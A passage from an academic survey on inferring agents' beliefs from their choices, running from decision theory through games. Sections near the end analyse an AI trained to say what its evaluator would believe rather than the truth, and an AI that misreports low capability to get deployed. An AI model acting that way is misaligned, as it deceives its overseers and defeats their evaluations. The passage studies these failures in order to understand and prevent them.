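The method also works for the cautious and ascetic husbands. It can't find the devastated husband's credence, because no amount of money would matter to him if his wife died. But it can show that he refuses to bet on failure for this reason, and not because he thinks failure is impossible.

Its drawback is that some of these preferences are between options nobody can offer him. Karni and Schmeidler's theorem also requires him to compare lotteries that give his wife different chances of survival, such as £100 and her certain survival against nothing and her certain death. He acts on only one opinion about the operation at a time.

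Baccelli argues that any complete solution must have this drawback if the agent can't influence the event. This is hard to dispute for the devastated and downhearted husbands, since their choices are identical to those of someone with other beliefs. The argument is less conclusive for agents like the cautious and ascetic husbands. Baccelli imagines someone who values £$x$ at $x$, $-x$, $\sqrt{x}$ or $-\sqrt{x}$ in four different events, and knows of no method that could recover this person's credences from choices alone, because their preferences in different events have too little in common.

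If we have to rely on what Mr Smith says about imaginary lotteries, we might wonder why we don't just ask him how likely the operation is to succeed. Baccelli answers that Karni and Schmeidler's method still uses his real bets, so the credence it finds is at least partly one he is prepared to act on.

### Letting the agent influence the event

Jacques Drèze suggested a different solution in 1961. In his example, we want to know how likely an archer thinks he is to hit a target. If we offer him £100 for a miss, he can miss on purpose, so accepting the bet doesn't show that he doubts his aim. But the way his preferences change when he changes his aim gives us information that Mr Smith's bets don't.

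Suppose that it costs the archer nothing to aim to hit or to miss, and that he cares about the result only for the money. We offer him various combinations of a prize for hitting and a prize for missing, and find that:

1. when the prize for hitting is much larger, another £1 for a hit is worth as much to him as another £8 for a miss
2. when the prize for missing is much larger, another £1 for a miss is worth as much to him as another £2 for a hit
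3. he is indifferent between £10 for a hit, with nothing for a miss, and £20 for a miss, with nothing for a hit.

When he is aiming to hit, we can therefore give a pound for a hit a weight of 8 and a pound for a miss a weight of 1. When he is aiming to miss, the weights are in the ratio 1 to 2, and the third finding makes them 2 and 4, since 8 × 10 = 4 × 20. Each weight is a probability multiplied by the value of a pound. Let $v_H$ be the value of a pound after a hit and $v_M$ its value after a miss. If we divide each weight by the value of a pound, the resulting probabilities have to add up to 1 whichever way he aims:

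$$\frac{8}{v_H}+\frac{1}{v_M}=1, \qquad \frac{2}{v_H}+\frac{4}{v_M}=1.$$

The only solution is $v_H = 10$ and $v_M = 5$. He thinks that he hits 80% of the time when he tries to hit and 20% of the time when he tries to miss, and money is worth twice as much to him after a hit. If we had assumed that money was always worth the same to him, we would have inferred from the first finding alone that he thinks he hits with probability 8/9 when he tries to. With Mr Smith we have only one equation of this kind, which leaves two unknowns.

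Baccelli proves a more general result. If an agent's choices fit a constant utility function, then no state-dependent utility function also fits them. This holds when the agent can bring about at least as many sets of probabilities as there are states, none of which is a weighted combination of the others. The proof assumes that influencing the event has no downside for the agent, and that the value of a prize doesn't depend on which bet the agent has taken, except through the state.

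Drèze thought that this kind of influence was the only way to identify beliefs from choices. Baccelli disagrees, because some agents use different probabilities for different bets without influencing anything. Someone who thinks the probability of rain is between 0.2 and 0.8, and judges every bet by its worst case, uses 0.2 for a bet on rain and 0.8 for a bet against it. This gives us two equations, as we had for the archer. However, the range may partly reflect a dislike of uncertainty rather than belief alone. And if an agent maximises expected utility with a single credence and has no influence on the event, we still can't separate what it believes from what it wants.

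In a causal game, the experimenter can sometimes influence the event instead. Suppose that attacking a weak signaller is worth 3 to the target and sparing a strong one is worth 1, but we don't know this. The signaller always defends. We announce that a biased coin will decide the signaller's strength, and vary the bias. The target switches between attacking and holding off when the probability of a strong signaller is 3/4, which shows that attacking a weak one is worth three times as much to it. We then return to the original game and force the signaller to be weak with probability $q$. The target starts to attack at $q = 1/6$, so its credence that the signaller is strong is

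$$\frac{3/4}{1-1/6} = 0.9.$$

This works only if the target accepts what we tell it about the coin. Another target might value both results equally but always treat the odds of a weak signaller as three times what we announce. It would treat a 1/6 chance that we force the signaller to be weak as a 3/8 chance. If its credence in the original game is 0.8, it will switch at exactly the same points, because 0.8 × 5/8 = 1/2. Baccelli reports a related result, that someone's choices under a stipulated belief aren't enough to identify their actual belief.

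### Betting on a proxy

Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, avoids asking the agent to bet on the event of interest. His example is a woman whose husband is paralysed but may recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, her credence that he will recover is 0.9. But she may value money much more if he is well enough to enjoy it with her, in which case her credence is below 0.9.

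Suppose her husband is in a trial of a new drug, and she knows he is equally likely to get the drug or a placebo. We ask her how likely it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is if he stays paralysed. Once we know what happened to him, we pay her only for the accuracy of the answer that applies. She may value money more or less if he recovers, but that changes the value of every possible reward for the first answer by the same factor, so she has no reason to distort it.

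Suppose she answers 0.80 if he recovers and 0.40 if he doesn't. Let $x$ be her overall credence that he will recover. Her two answers have to average out to the known 50% chance that he got the drug:

$$0.80x + 0.40(1-x) = 0.50, \quad \text{so } x = 0.25.$$

This gives a probability for each combination:

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

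The trial makes no difference to his chances of recovery if he got the placebo, so her credence that he would have recovered without the trial is 0.05/0.50 = 0.10, not 0.90. For her to be indifferent about the insurance at that credence, she must value a dollar 81 times as much if he recovers as if he doesn't. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how far a bet could mislead us.

Paying her directly for an accurate forecast of his recovery would not have helped. The quadratic scoring rule, a common way to pay for forecasts, deducts a penalty that grows with the square of the error. People who care only about the expected amount of money do best under this rule by reporting their true credence, but with these utilities the woman would do best to report 0.90.

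Tsakas calls the drug a proxy for the husband's recovery. A proxy has to meet four conditions:

1. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care about the proxy.
2. Some fact about the proxy, here that he got the placebo, leaves her original credence unchanged.
3. She accepts the stated probabilities for the proxy.
4. She thinks that the proxy and his recovery are related.

If we grant the first condition, we can tell from her answers whether the fourth holds, because they would be equal if she thought the drug made no difference. Her choices can't confirm any of the first three. The method therefore replaces the assumption that she values money equally whatever happens to her husband with assumptions that are usually easier to accept. If the drug is a doubtful proxy, because she might care about its side effects or expect a placebo to help, we can look for another. For example,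 we could tell her that a doctor has predicted a recovery, and that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan. Once she knows whether her husband has recovered, it will hardly matter to her whether the doctor was a charlatan.

The result is somewhat sensitive to errors in her answers. If she had said 0.45 instead of 0.40, we would have inferred a credence of about 0.06 instead of 0.10.

In a causal game, the first condition means that the proxy can affect the agent's utility only through the variable we are asking about. A designer can ensure this for the utility in the graph. But a trained system may value something else, and then we have to assume that it doesn't care about the proxy either.

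### Ranking propositions instead of bets

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed bets from the theory. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), agents rank propositions by how much they would welcome learning that each one is true. "It will be fine tomorrow", "I will take an umbrella" and "it will rain and I will take an umbrella" all belong to one ranking. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each way is if the proposition is true. The theory no longer needs impossible acts, such as one that results in "£50 and my wife is alive" if she dies.

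The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that a ranking which satisfies certain axioms has a representation of this kind, but usually more than one set of probabilities fits the ranking. Suppose someone gives fine weather a probability of 0.4 and a desirability of 1.5, and wet weather a probability of 0.6 and a desirability of −1, so that the probability-weighted average is 0. Someone else could have the second set of numbers below and rank every proposition the same way.

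| | First probability | First desirability | Second probability | Second desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.86 |
| Wet | 0.6 | −1 | 0.3 | −2 |
| Fine or wet | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first person thinks that wet weather is more likely, and the second thinks that fine weather is. To get the second set of numbers from the first, we choose a constant $c$, here 0.5, and set

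$$P'(X) = P(X)\,\big(1 + c\,D(X)\big), \qquad D'(X) = \frac{D(X)}{1 + c\,D(X)},$$

where $P$ is probability and $D$ is desirability. This works for any $c$ that keeps $1 + c\,D(X)$ positive. The new probabilities still add up correctly, because both $P(X)$ and $P(X)D(X)$ do. The new desirability rises whenever the old one does, so the ranking stays the same. And $P'(X)D'(X)$ equals $P(X)D(X)$, so once again the agent's preferences fix the product of probability and desirability, while each of them can vary separately.

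This ambiguity is more limited than Mr Smith's, where any nonzero probabilities would fit, because only a single number, $c$, is left open. The ambiguity disappears if there is no limit to how good or how bad propositions can be, since any $c$ other than zero would then give some proposition a negative probability. The philosopher James Joyce instead adds the agent's judgements about which of two propositions is more probable. Like Karni and Schmeidler's lotteries, these judgements are evidence beyond the agent's choices.

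### Agents that may be irrational

All of these methods assume that the agent chooses sensibly given its beliefs and desires. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer without that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains everything about how the agent chooses, including its biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy and tries to infer which planner and reward function produced it.

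Any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that would turn one into the other. Suppose the target in the attack game holds off after a defence and attacks after a retreat. At least four explanations are possible:

| What the target wants | How it chooses | What it must believe about the signaller |
|---|---|---|
| To spare strong signallers and attack weak ones | Takes the option it expects to be best | A signaller that defends is probably strong |
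| To attack strong signallers and spare weak ones | Takes the option it expects to be worst | A signaller that defends is probably strong |
| To hold off after a defence and attack after a retreat, for its own sake | Takes the option with the highest immediate reward | Nothing |
| Nothing | Follows this rule whatever it wants | Nothing |

The second explanation attributes the opposite desires to the target but the same belief. The last two are a bigger problem for inferring belief, because a target that simply likes making these moves could make them without any opinion about strength.

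Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity doesn't rule out the last three explanations, which we would normally dismiss as far-fetched. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any planner and reward function that fit the policy contain enough information to reproduce it, so together they can't be much simpler than the policy. The last two explanations consist of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The explanation that people would find reasonable is more complex, because it also has to specify which of the agent's actions are mistakes. The second explanation reverses both the reward function and the planner, which adds only a line or two.

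Part of this argument is informal. A program's length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined precisely.

Further experiments can remove some ambiguities, but observing the agent in more environments need not remove this one, because a planner can specify what the agent does in every environment. If we know nothing about someone's rationality, any policy we adopt on their behalf could serve them badly, because under some reward function it does at least half as badly as the worst possible policy.

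Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what the agent wants or how it reasons, which no observation can supply. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Lewis and Davidson made such assumptions openly when they said that we should interpret people as mostly reasonable. Assumptions that work for people may not suit a trained AI system.

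### Training an agent to report its beliefs

We could try to avoid the problem by training an agent to tell us what it believes. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this challenge "eliciting latent knowledge". The difficult questions are about variables that are latent for the developers, meaning that the developers can't observe them directly and so can't check the agent's answers.

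An agent's answer to a question is also a choice, so it too depends on what the agent wants. When we pay someone for an accurate forecast, we rely on them already wanting money. Developers who train an AI system are instead trying to shape what it wants, so that it keeps answering honestly after training, when nobody rewards it for doing so.

Friedl and colleagues make the aim precise with two causal models, one of the real environment and one that is the agent's subjective model of it. An answer is truthful if it is correct in the real environment. It is honest if it is the most probable answer according to the subjective model, given what the agent has observed. A target in the attack game that says "strong" after every defence is always honest, but it is truthful only nine times out of ten. The two referees who wrongly ruled a player offside also gave honest but untruthful answers.

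Rewarding truthful answers can encourage honesty, because an agent that wants to be right as often as possible will give its best guess. This assumes that a correct answer is worth the same in every state. If correctly answering "weak" were worth nine times as much to the target as correctly answering "strong", the target would say "weak" even when 80% sure that the signaller was strong.

Friedl and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable agent's honest and truthful answers coincide if its observations leave only one possible answer to the question. They use the recovery theorem, by which an agent that performs nearly optimally after many interventions must have a nearly correct causal model. The condition on observations is demanding, and the target in the attack game doesn't meet it because strong and weak signallers both defend.

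### How correct feedback can produce the wrong goal

Suppose developers train an agent to say whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. The engineer never makes a mistake during training. Later, the developers ask it about code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

The training rewards an agent for saying whether the code is correct, but it equally rewards an agent for saying what the engineer would think. These goals lead to the same answers throughout training and to different ones afterwards, as in this example with invented credences:

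| | Typical code in training | New code with a subtle bug |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's credence that the code is correct | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Agent's credence that the engineer would call it correct | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Answer if it wants to be right | "Correct" | "Incorrect" |
| Answer if it wants to agree with the engineer | "Correct" | "Correct" |

The agent has the same beliefs in the last two rows. An observer who sees the agent call the new code correct can't tell whether it missed the bug or found it and expects the engineer to miss it.

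The main theorem of Friedl and colleagues generalises this example. Suppose an evaluator marks every answer correctly during training but would make mistakes in some other situation. If training may produce any agent that performs optimally during training, then it may produce one that reports what the evaluator would believe, instead of an honest one.

The proof starts from the fact that the evaluator is always right during training, so the policies that are best for answering correctly are also the best for agreeing with the evaluator. An agent that has a correct model of the world and always wants to agree with the evaluator therefore performs optimally during training, and by assumption training may produce it. But when the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the evaluator's wrong answer while believing something else.

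A companion theorem reaches a stronger conclusion for evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the agent can learn to predict the mistakes, every optimal agent will be dishonest. For instance, if the engineer always overlooks a certain kind of error, an agent gets the most reward by calling code with that error correct. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the engineer marks one answer in twenty wrongly at random, the agent still gets the most reward by saying what it believes.

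Better evaluators would help, but they wouldn't remove the problem. The developers could give the engineer automated tests or a team of colleagues to reduce mistakes, but the theorem would still apply if the improved evaluation went wrong in even one situation.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that training may produce the wrong agent, but it doesn't estimate how likely this is. It relies mainly on the assumption that training doesn't favour one optimal agent over another, and real training methods may well favour some. If wanting to be right is easier to learn than predicting a particular engineer's opinions, training might usually produce honest agents. It might also do the opposite, and the theorem doesn't determine which.

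To simplify the problem, Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. If an advanced system thought about code in terms that had no human equivalent, it wouldn't be clear what would count as an honest answer to our question. They simplify further by asking the agent only for its best guess, so an agent that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure can give the same honest answer.

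The result concerns training in which the feedback depends only on the agent's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could base feedback on the system's internals. In the code example, the two credences in the table are different quantities, and the agent needs to estimate both to know when the engineer will be wrong. If developers could find the agent's estimate of whether the code is correct, they could reward the agent for answers that match that estimate.

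Developers would still have to find the right estimate in the agent's internal activity. If they train a probe to do this using code that the engineer has marked, the training data has the same ambiguity as it did for the agent. On that code, "this is correct" and "the engineer would call this correct" are either both true or both false, so the probe might detect either. Developers could plant bugs that the engineer would miss and see which of the two the probe detects. This would test the probe on bugs that the developers understand, but they would have to assume that it works the same way on bugs they could not have found themselves.

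## Beliefs about other players, in and out of equilibrium

A weak signaller that defends is counting on the target to hold off. The signaller's strength is fixed, but the target's reply depends on what the target thinks signallers do, which depends on what signallers expect of the target. An observer can use this dependence by assuming that each player reasons sensibly about the other. Stronger assumptions let the observer infer a player's belief more precisely, but the inference then relies less on that player's own choices.

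### What a best response shows

Let us first assume only that the target maximises its expected utility. We know its payoffs and its whole policy, which is to hold off after a defence and attack after a retreat, and the target knows that nine signallers in ten are strong. Let $s$ and $w$ be the probabilities that the target gives to a strong and a weak signaller defending. Its policy is a best response if it expects at least half of defenders to be strong and at least half of retreaters to be weak:

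$$0.9s \ge 0.1w, \qquad 0.1(1-w) \ge 0.9(1-s).$$

The condition on retreaters is harder to meet because so few signallers are weak. The target must think strong signallers defend at least 8/9 of the time and weak ones retreat at least nine times as often as strong ones. A target meets both conditions if it expects every signaller to defend, or if it expects strong signallers to defend and weak ones to retreat. Targets with these two beliefs have the same policy, though the first thinks one defender in ten is bluffing and the second thinks none are.

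We can infer an exact credence only when the target is indifferent. If it deliberately randomises between attacking and holding off after a defence, the two options must have the same expected value for it, so its credence that the signaller is strong is exactly 1/2. But it is hard to know whether a target is randomising. If half of all defences lead to an attack, the targets might instead differ in their beliefs, with some confident that the signaller is strong and others confident that it is weak.

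We also needed to know the target's payoffs, and in a game we can't work these out from choices without knowing something about beliefs. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued this in "Revealed Preference, Belief, and Game Theory" (2000), against economists who define preferences by choices. He held that preferences and beliefs together explain choices. Players choose strategies, and the outcome depends on what the others do. If a weak signaller thinks the target never attacks, its decision to defend shows that it likes defending. If it thinks the target attacks only after a retreat, the same decision may show only that it dislikes being attacked. The payoffs also rank outcomes that no player can choose between. The target, for instance, can't choose whether the signaller it attacks is strong or weak.

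Aguirregabiria (2020), in *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition*, makes a similar point by counting unknowns. Two firms each choose a high or a low price. Under any given market conditions, a firm's choices give the researcher one number, how often it chooses the low price, but there are three unknowns: the firm's belief about its rival's price, how much more the firm would earn from a high price than a low one if the rival's price is high, and how much more it would earn if the rival's price is low.

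If the researcher can calculate these two profit differences from data on sales and costs, only the belief is left. Call the differences $\Delta_H$ and $\Delta_L$, and let $Q$ be the average difference that the firm's choices imply it expects. Its credence that the rival will charge a high price is then

$$b = \frac{Q-\Delta_L}{\Delta_H-\Delta_L}.$$

This works only if $\Delta_H$ and $\Delta_L$ are different. A firm whose best price doesn't depend on its rival's price reveals nothing about what it expects the rival to do.

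### What equilibrium adds

Most researchers don't have such data, and assume that the players are in equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, asked what players would have to know for this to be true. They interpret a mixed strategy as the other players' uncertainty about what a player will do, which they call a conjecture, and not as a player tossing a coin. In a game with two players, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows

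1. the other's payoffs
2. that the other is rational
3. the other's conjecture.

If the target knows what the signaller wants and expects, then any move the target thinks the signaller might make must be a best response to what the signaller expects. The same goes for what the signaller thinks the target might do. Each conjecture therefore includes only best responses to the other, as a Nash equilibrium requires.

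With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger need stronger conditions. The players must have a common prior, meaning that their beliefs differ only because they have different information. Their conjectures must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* finds such justifications unsatisfactory, partly because of doubts about the common prior.

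The third condition is awkward for an observer trying to discover the players' beliefs, because it requires each player to know the other's already. If we assume equilibrium in the attack game, we can calculate the target's credence from how often weak signallers defend, without observing the target. *Identification of Biased Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data* (Aguirregabiria and Xie, 2016) describes this as common practice in studies of real markets, where researchers infer a player's beliefs from the other players' behaviour and use the player's own choices to estimate what it wants. The beliefs therefore come from the equilibrium assumption, and the player's choices can at most show that something in the model is wrong.

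### Rationalizability

A weaker assumption is that the players are rational and that this is common knowledge. Strategies consistent with this assumption are called rationalizable. Bernheim and Pearce introduced the concept in 1984. The players' beliefs about each other don't have to be correct. As Aguirregabiria points out, if a game has several equilibria, the players may each expect a different one.

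In the attack game, we can still infer a lot from this assumption. A weak signaller will defend only if it thinks defending makes the target at least 50 percentage points more likely to hold off than retreating does, and a strong signaller will retreat only if it thinks retreating makes the target at least 50 points more likely to hold off than defending does. If the signaller's beliefs about the target don't depend on its own strength, it can't meet both conditions, so a rational signaller is never more likely to defend when weak than when strong. A target that understands this will have a credence of at least 0.9 that a defender is strong, unless it was certain that the signaller wouldn't defend. In that case, these assumptions don't limit what it believes after seeing the signaller defend.

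| What we assume | Credence in "strong" of a target that holds off after a defence |
|---|---|
| The target maximises expected utility | 0.5 to 1 |
| Both players are rational, this is common knowledge, and the target thought a defence possible | 0.9 to 1 |
| The players are in the equilibrium where all signallers defend | 0.9 |

The target's choice contributes only to the first row. In the other two, we could have worked out the credence before the target moved.

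### Raising the stakes in public

When we secretly raised the target's payoff $k$ for attacking a weak signaller, the target switched to attacking at $k = 9$. If both players instead know $k$, the target's credence after a defence stays at 0.9 for $k$ up to 9. When $k$ is above 9, weak signallers defend only with probability $9/k$, and the target attacks half of all defences.

These figures follow from indifference, since a player mixes moves only when they have the same expected payoff. A weak signaller that retreats is attacked and gets 1. If it defends, it gets 2 when the target holds off and 0 when the target attacks. It is therefore indifferent between retreating and defending if the target attacks half the time when the signaller defends.

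The target will do this only if it is indifferent too. If its credence after a defence is $q$, holding off is worth $q$ and attacking is worth $k(1-q)$, so $q = k/(k+1)$. If weak signallers defend with probability $p$, the target's credence is also the share of defenders that are strong. Therefore

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.1p} = \frac{k}{k+1}, \quad \text{which gives } p = \frac{9}{k}.$$

The experimenter has changed the belief by measuring it. Half of the weak signallers defend, and the target's credence is 0.947, only because the experimenter chose $k = 18$. The target also attacks half of all defences at any higher $k$, so we can't even tell from its behaviour that its credence depends on the stakes.

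We can still recover the original 0.9 if we know how often weak signallers defend. Before a signaller moves, the odds that it is strong are $kp$ to 1. With $k = 18$ and $p = \tfrac12$, the odds are 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. But this calculation assumes equilibrium and uses the signaller's behaviour to infer what the target believes.

### Changing the other player's payoffs

Aguirregabiria and Xie use the fact that players respond to each other's incentives. If we openly change one player's payoffs and keep the second player's the same, any change in the second player's behaviour must come from that player's beliefs. They applied this to an experiment by Goeree and Holt, in which 25 "row" players and 25 "column" players each chose between A and B. A column player got 80 cents if the choices differed and 40 cents if they matched. A row player normally got 80 cents for a match and 40 cents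 otherwise, but when both players chose A, the row player got 320 cents in one version of the game and 44 cents in another.

| Row's payoff if both choose A | Row players who chose B | Column players who chose B | Row players choosing B in equilibrium | Column players choosing B in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 52% | 52% | 50% | 50% |
| 320 cents | 4% | 84% | 50% | 88% |
| 44 cents | 92% | 20% | 50% | 9% |

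The equilibrium figures assume that players value money in proportion to its amount. In equilibrium, row players would choose B half the time in every version, just as the target attacks half of all defences at every $k$ above 9. The real row players favoured whichever action offered more money, so an observer who assumed equilibrium would have predicted their choices badly.

The column players seem to have seen this coming. To test this properly, we have to allow for the fact that we don't know how much they value an extra 40 cents. Let $B_t$ be their average credence that the row player will choose B in version $t$. The average advantage they see in choosing B themselves is

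$$S_t = \alpha + \beta B_t,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on how they value money, and so are the same in every version. We can estimate $S_t$ from the share of column players who chose B, if we know how individual tastes vary around the average. One common assumption makes $S_t$ the logarithm of the odds of choosing B. Comparing three versions then removes both unknowns:

$$\frac{S_3-S_1}{S_2-S_1} = \frac{B_3-B_1}{B_2-B_1}.$$

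If the column players' beliefs are correct, the right side must equal the same ratio calculated from the row players' actual choices. In the order of the table, the column players' choices give −0.93 and the row players' choices give −0.83. Aguirregabiria and Xie found no significant difference in any of their tests, but with only 25 players in each role, the tests could easily have missed moderate errors in beliefs.

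The test would miss some errors no matter how many people took part. If column players thought the row players' choices moved only half as far from 50% as they really did, every difference between their beliefs would be halved and the ratio would stay the same. To find the beliefs themselves, we generally need to know them in two versions, either by asking the players or by assuming their beliefs were correct.

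In this game, knowing the column players' beliefs in one version is enough to infer their beliefs in the others, because their payoffs are symmetrical and $S_t$ is proportional to $1-2B_t$. If we assume that they correctly expected 4% of row players to choose B in the 320-cent version, we can infer from their choices that they expected 48% to do so in the 80-cent version and 88% in the 44-cent version. The actual figures were 52% and 92%.

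The method therefore needs the following:

1. The player's own payoffs stay the same while the other player's change. The ratio test needs three such versions, or two if the player's payoffs are symmetrical.
2. The player's behaviour changes between versions.
3. Individual differences in taste and belief don't depend on the version, and the researcher knows how they are distributed. The researcher can instead estimate the distribution by offering each player a random private payment for choosing one of the options.
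4. To find the beliefs themselves, the researcher knows them in two versions, or in one if the payoffs are symmetrical.

The attack game can easily fail the second condition. If we openly cut the signaller's reward for avoiding an attack from 2 to 0.5, weak signallers would retreat, and a target that understood this would become certain that defenders are strong. But the target already holds off after every defence, so its behaviour would not change.

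We can't use the method to infer what Goeree and Holt's row players believed, because the column players' payoffs never changed. The 96% of row players who chose A for a chance at 320 cents may have thought column players were fairly likely to choose A, or they may have cared a great deal about 320 cents.

### Evidence of mistaken beliefs

Aguirregabiria and Xie found clearer errors in an experiment by Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels. Each member of a group chose between a safe payment and a risky option that paid €15 if enough of the others also chose it, and nothing otherwise. Changing how many others were needed affects only how likely success is, not what a player gets from success or failure. These are the estimates for groups of seven with a safe payment of €3.

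| Others who must also take the risk | Estimated credence that enough will | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Four | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Two | 0.56 | Over 0.99 |

People were too optimistic when coordination was hard and too pessimistic when it was easy. When the safe payment was €12 or €13.50, the test did not reject the hypothesis that beliefs were correct, and the results for intermediate payments were mixed.

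The estimates in the table depend on assuming that players had correct beliefs in a few other versions of the game. Aguirregabiria and Xie chose these versions partly by finding where the test came closest to accepting correct beliefs. When the safe payment was €13.50, the assumption led to the absurd result that players valued €13.50 less than €12. Aguirregabiria and Xie took this as a sign that the assumption was wrong there.

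In real markets, researchers can't change firms' payoffs, so they look for a variable that affects one firm's profits but not its rival's. Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, studied where retail chains opened stores. They assume that a rival's stores from the previous year don't directly affect a chain's profits, though the chain's own existing stores affect its cost of opening more. They also assume that a chain has correct beliefs about what its rival will do near the rival's existing stores. They found that beliefs about other places were significantly biased, and that assuming correct beliefs everywhere made competition seem to matter less than it did.

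*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that Burger King, but not McDonald's, had biased beliefs in the early years of British fast food. In an earlier draft of his paper on firms' beliefs, Aguirregabiria (2019) notes that the number of McDonald's restaurants in an area had almost no effect on whether Burger King opened there, while McDonald's did respond to Burger King. Standard equilibrium models of competing chains can't explain this pattern.

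An agent that acts poorly on a correct belief can appear to hold a mistaken one. Aguirregabiria describes a study of the Texas electricity market by Hortaçsu and Puller, who had data on firms' costs and could calculate what each firm should have bid. Large firms bid close to their best responses, but small ones did not. After interviewing traders, Hortaçsu and Puller concluded that small firms' bidding departments had little strategic ability. A firm might predict its rivals perfectly and still not know how to calculate its best bid, and a researcher who assumed that it was best-responding would infer that its beliefs were wrong.

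Equilibrium may be a safer assumption when players have experience with the game. After Britain deregulated its electricity market, firms' bids varied widely and changed often in the first year, but were very stable after three years, although demand and costs had hardly changed. A study of this market attributes the change to firms learning about each other.

### When players have different models of the game

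In all these cases, the players agree about what game they are playing. Foxabbott and colleagues drop this assumption too. In their framework, a game comes with a set of subjective models. Each model contains a multi-agent influence diagram and the probability each agent assigns to each model in the set. Because the models describe beliefs about models, even a small set can represent an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs.

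Two models are enough for their example of an AI system that misunderstands why a human is testing it. The AI's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The AI sees its capability and reports it, truthfully or not. The human then decides whether to deploy the AI.

| | Human's model, which is correct | AI's model |
|---|---|---|
| What the human sees | The AI's capability and its report | Only the report |
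| Human's payoff for deploying | 1 if the report is true, −5 if it is false | 1 if capability is low, −5 if it is high |
| Human's payoff for not deploying | 0 | 0 |
| AI's payoff | 1 if deployed, −1 if not | 1 if deployed, −1 if not |

The human knows that the AI has the wrong model, while the AI thinks that its model is common knowledge.

In one equilibrium of the human's model, the AI reports truthfully and the human deploys it only if its report is true. In one equilibrium of the AI's model, the AI always reports low capability and the human deploys it only after such a report. The human then learns nothing from the report, but deploying is still worthwhile because its expected utility is $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0.4$.

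We expect each agent to play its part in the equilibrium of its own model. The AI then always reports low capability, and the human deploys it only if the report is true. These strategies are not an equilibrium in either model. In the human's model, the AI gets $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ on average and could get 1 by being truthful. In the AI's model, the human can't tell whether a report is true, and would do best to deploy the AI after every report of low capability.

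When a highly capable AI hides its capability and this stops it from being deployed, an observer who assumed equilibrium in the true game might conclude that the AI doesn't want to be deployed. If the observer knew that it does, they could infer that it thinks reporting low capability is at least as likely to get it deployed as reporting high capability. This is a belief about what the human will do. The AI's report doesn't show why it believes this, or what it thinks the human believes.

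Most work on games of this kind follows the economist John Harsanyi in assuming a common prior, but the players here cannot have one. The AI gives probability zero to the human's model whichever model is true, so a common prior would also have to give it probability zero, yet the human is certain of it.

### Reasoning up from the simplest belief

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that Nash equilibria exist in their framework if the set of models and the agents' options are finite and agents don't forget what they have seen and done. But agents in these equilibria can have strange expectations. The human is certain that the AI's model is false, so a policy of acting randomly if that model were true doesn't lower the human's expected payoff. In one Nash equilibrium, the human has this policy and the AI always reports low capability. The AI then expects random behaviour from a human who, as far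 as it knows, understands the game and wants to do well in it.

They therefore propose a "recursive best response" solution, which limits how many layers of belief about belief the agents have. The solution starts at the deepest layer, where an agent treats the others' behaviour as fixed, and works upwards:

1. The AI thinks that the human expects it to report truthfully.
2. In the AI's model, a human who expects this will deploy it only if it reports low capability.
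3. The AI therefore always reports low capability.
4. The human, who knows how the AI sees the situation, predicts this. Since the human can see the AI's true capability, the human deploys it only if the report is true.

As we expected, each agent then does what is best according to its own beliefs and expects the other to do the same.

If the AI instead thought that the human expected random reports, it would think the human learned nothing from its report. It would then expect to be deployed whatever it reported, since deploying is worth 0.4 to the human on average, and it would have no reason to hide its capability. Whether the AI has a reason to lie can therefore depend on what it thinks the human expects it to do, and that belief is hard to observe directly.

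The solution also describes agents that haven't yet learned from experience. The AI expects to be deployed every time, and is wrong whenever its capability is high. After many rounds it might notice. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) proposes a form of equilibrium for players whose models are wrong. Among the possibilities it considers, each player settles on the one that best fits what it has seen. If the AI never considers that the human can see its capability, it might attribute its rejections to chance. Because it never reports high capability, it never finds out that reporting it truthfully would get it deployed.

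## Beliefs at decisions that are never reached

An agent that never tries a particular move doesn't find out how others would reply to it. The agent may still avoid the move only because of the reply it believes would follow. That belief then explains the agent's behavior, but it is about a decision that an observer never sees anyone make.

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If the first firm enters, the incumbent can share the market or start a price war.

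| What happens | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 0 | 6 |
| It enters and the incumbent shares | 2 | 2 |
| It enters and the incumbent starts a price war | −4 | 0 |

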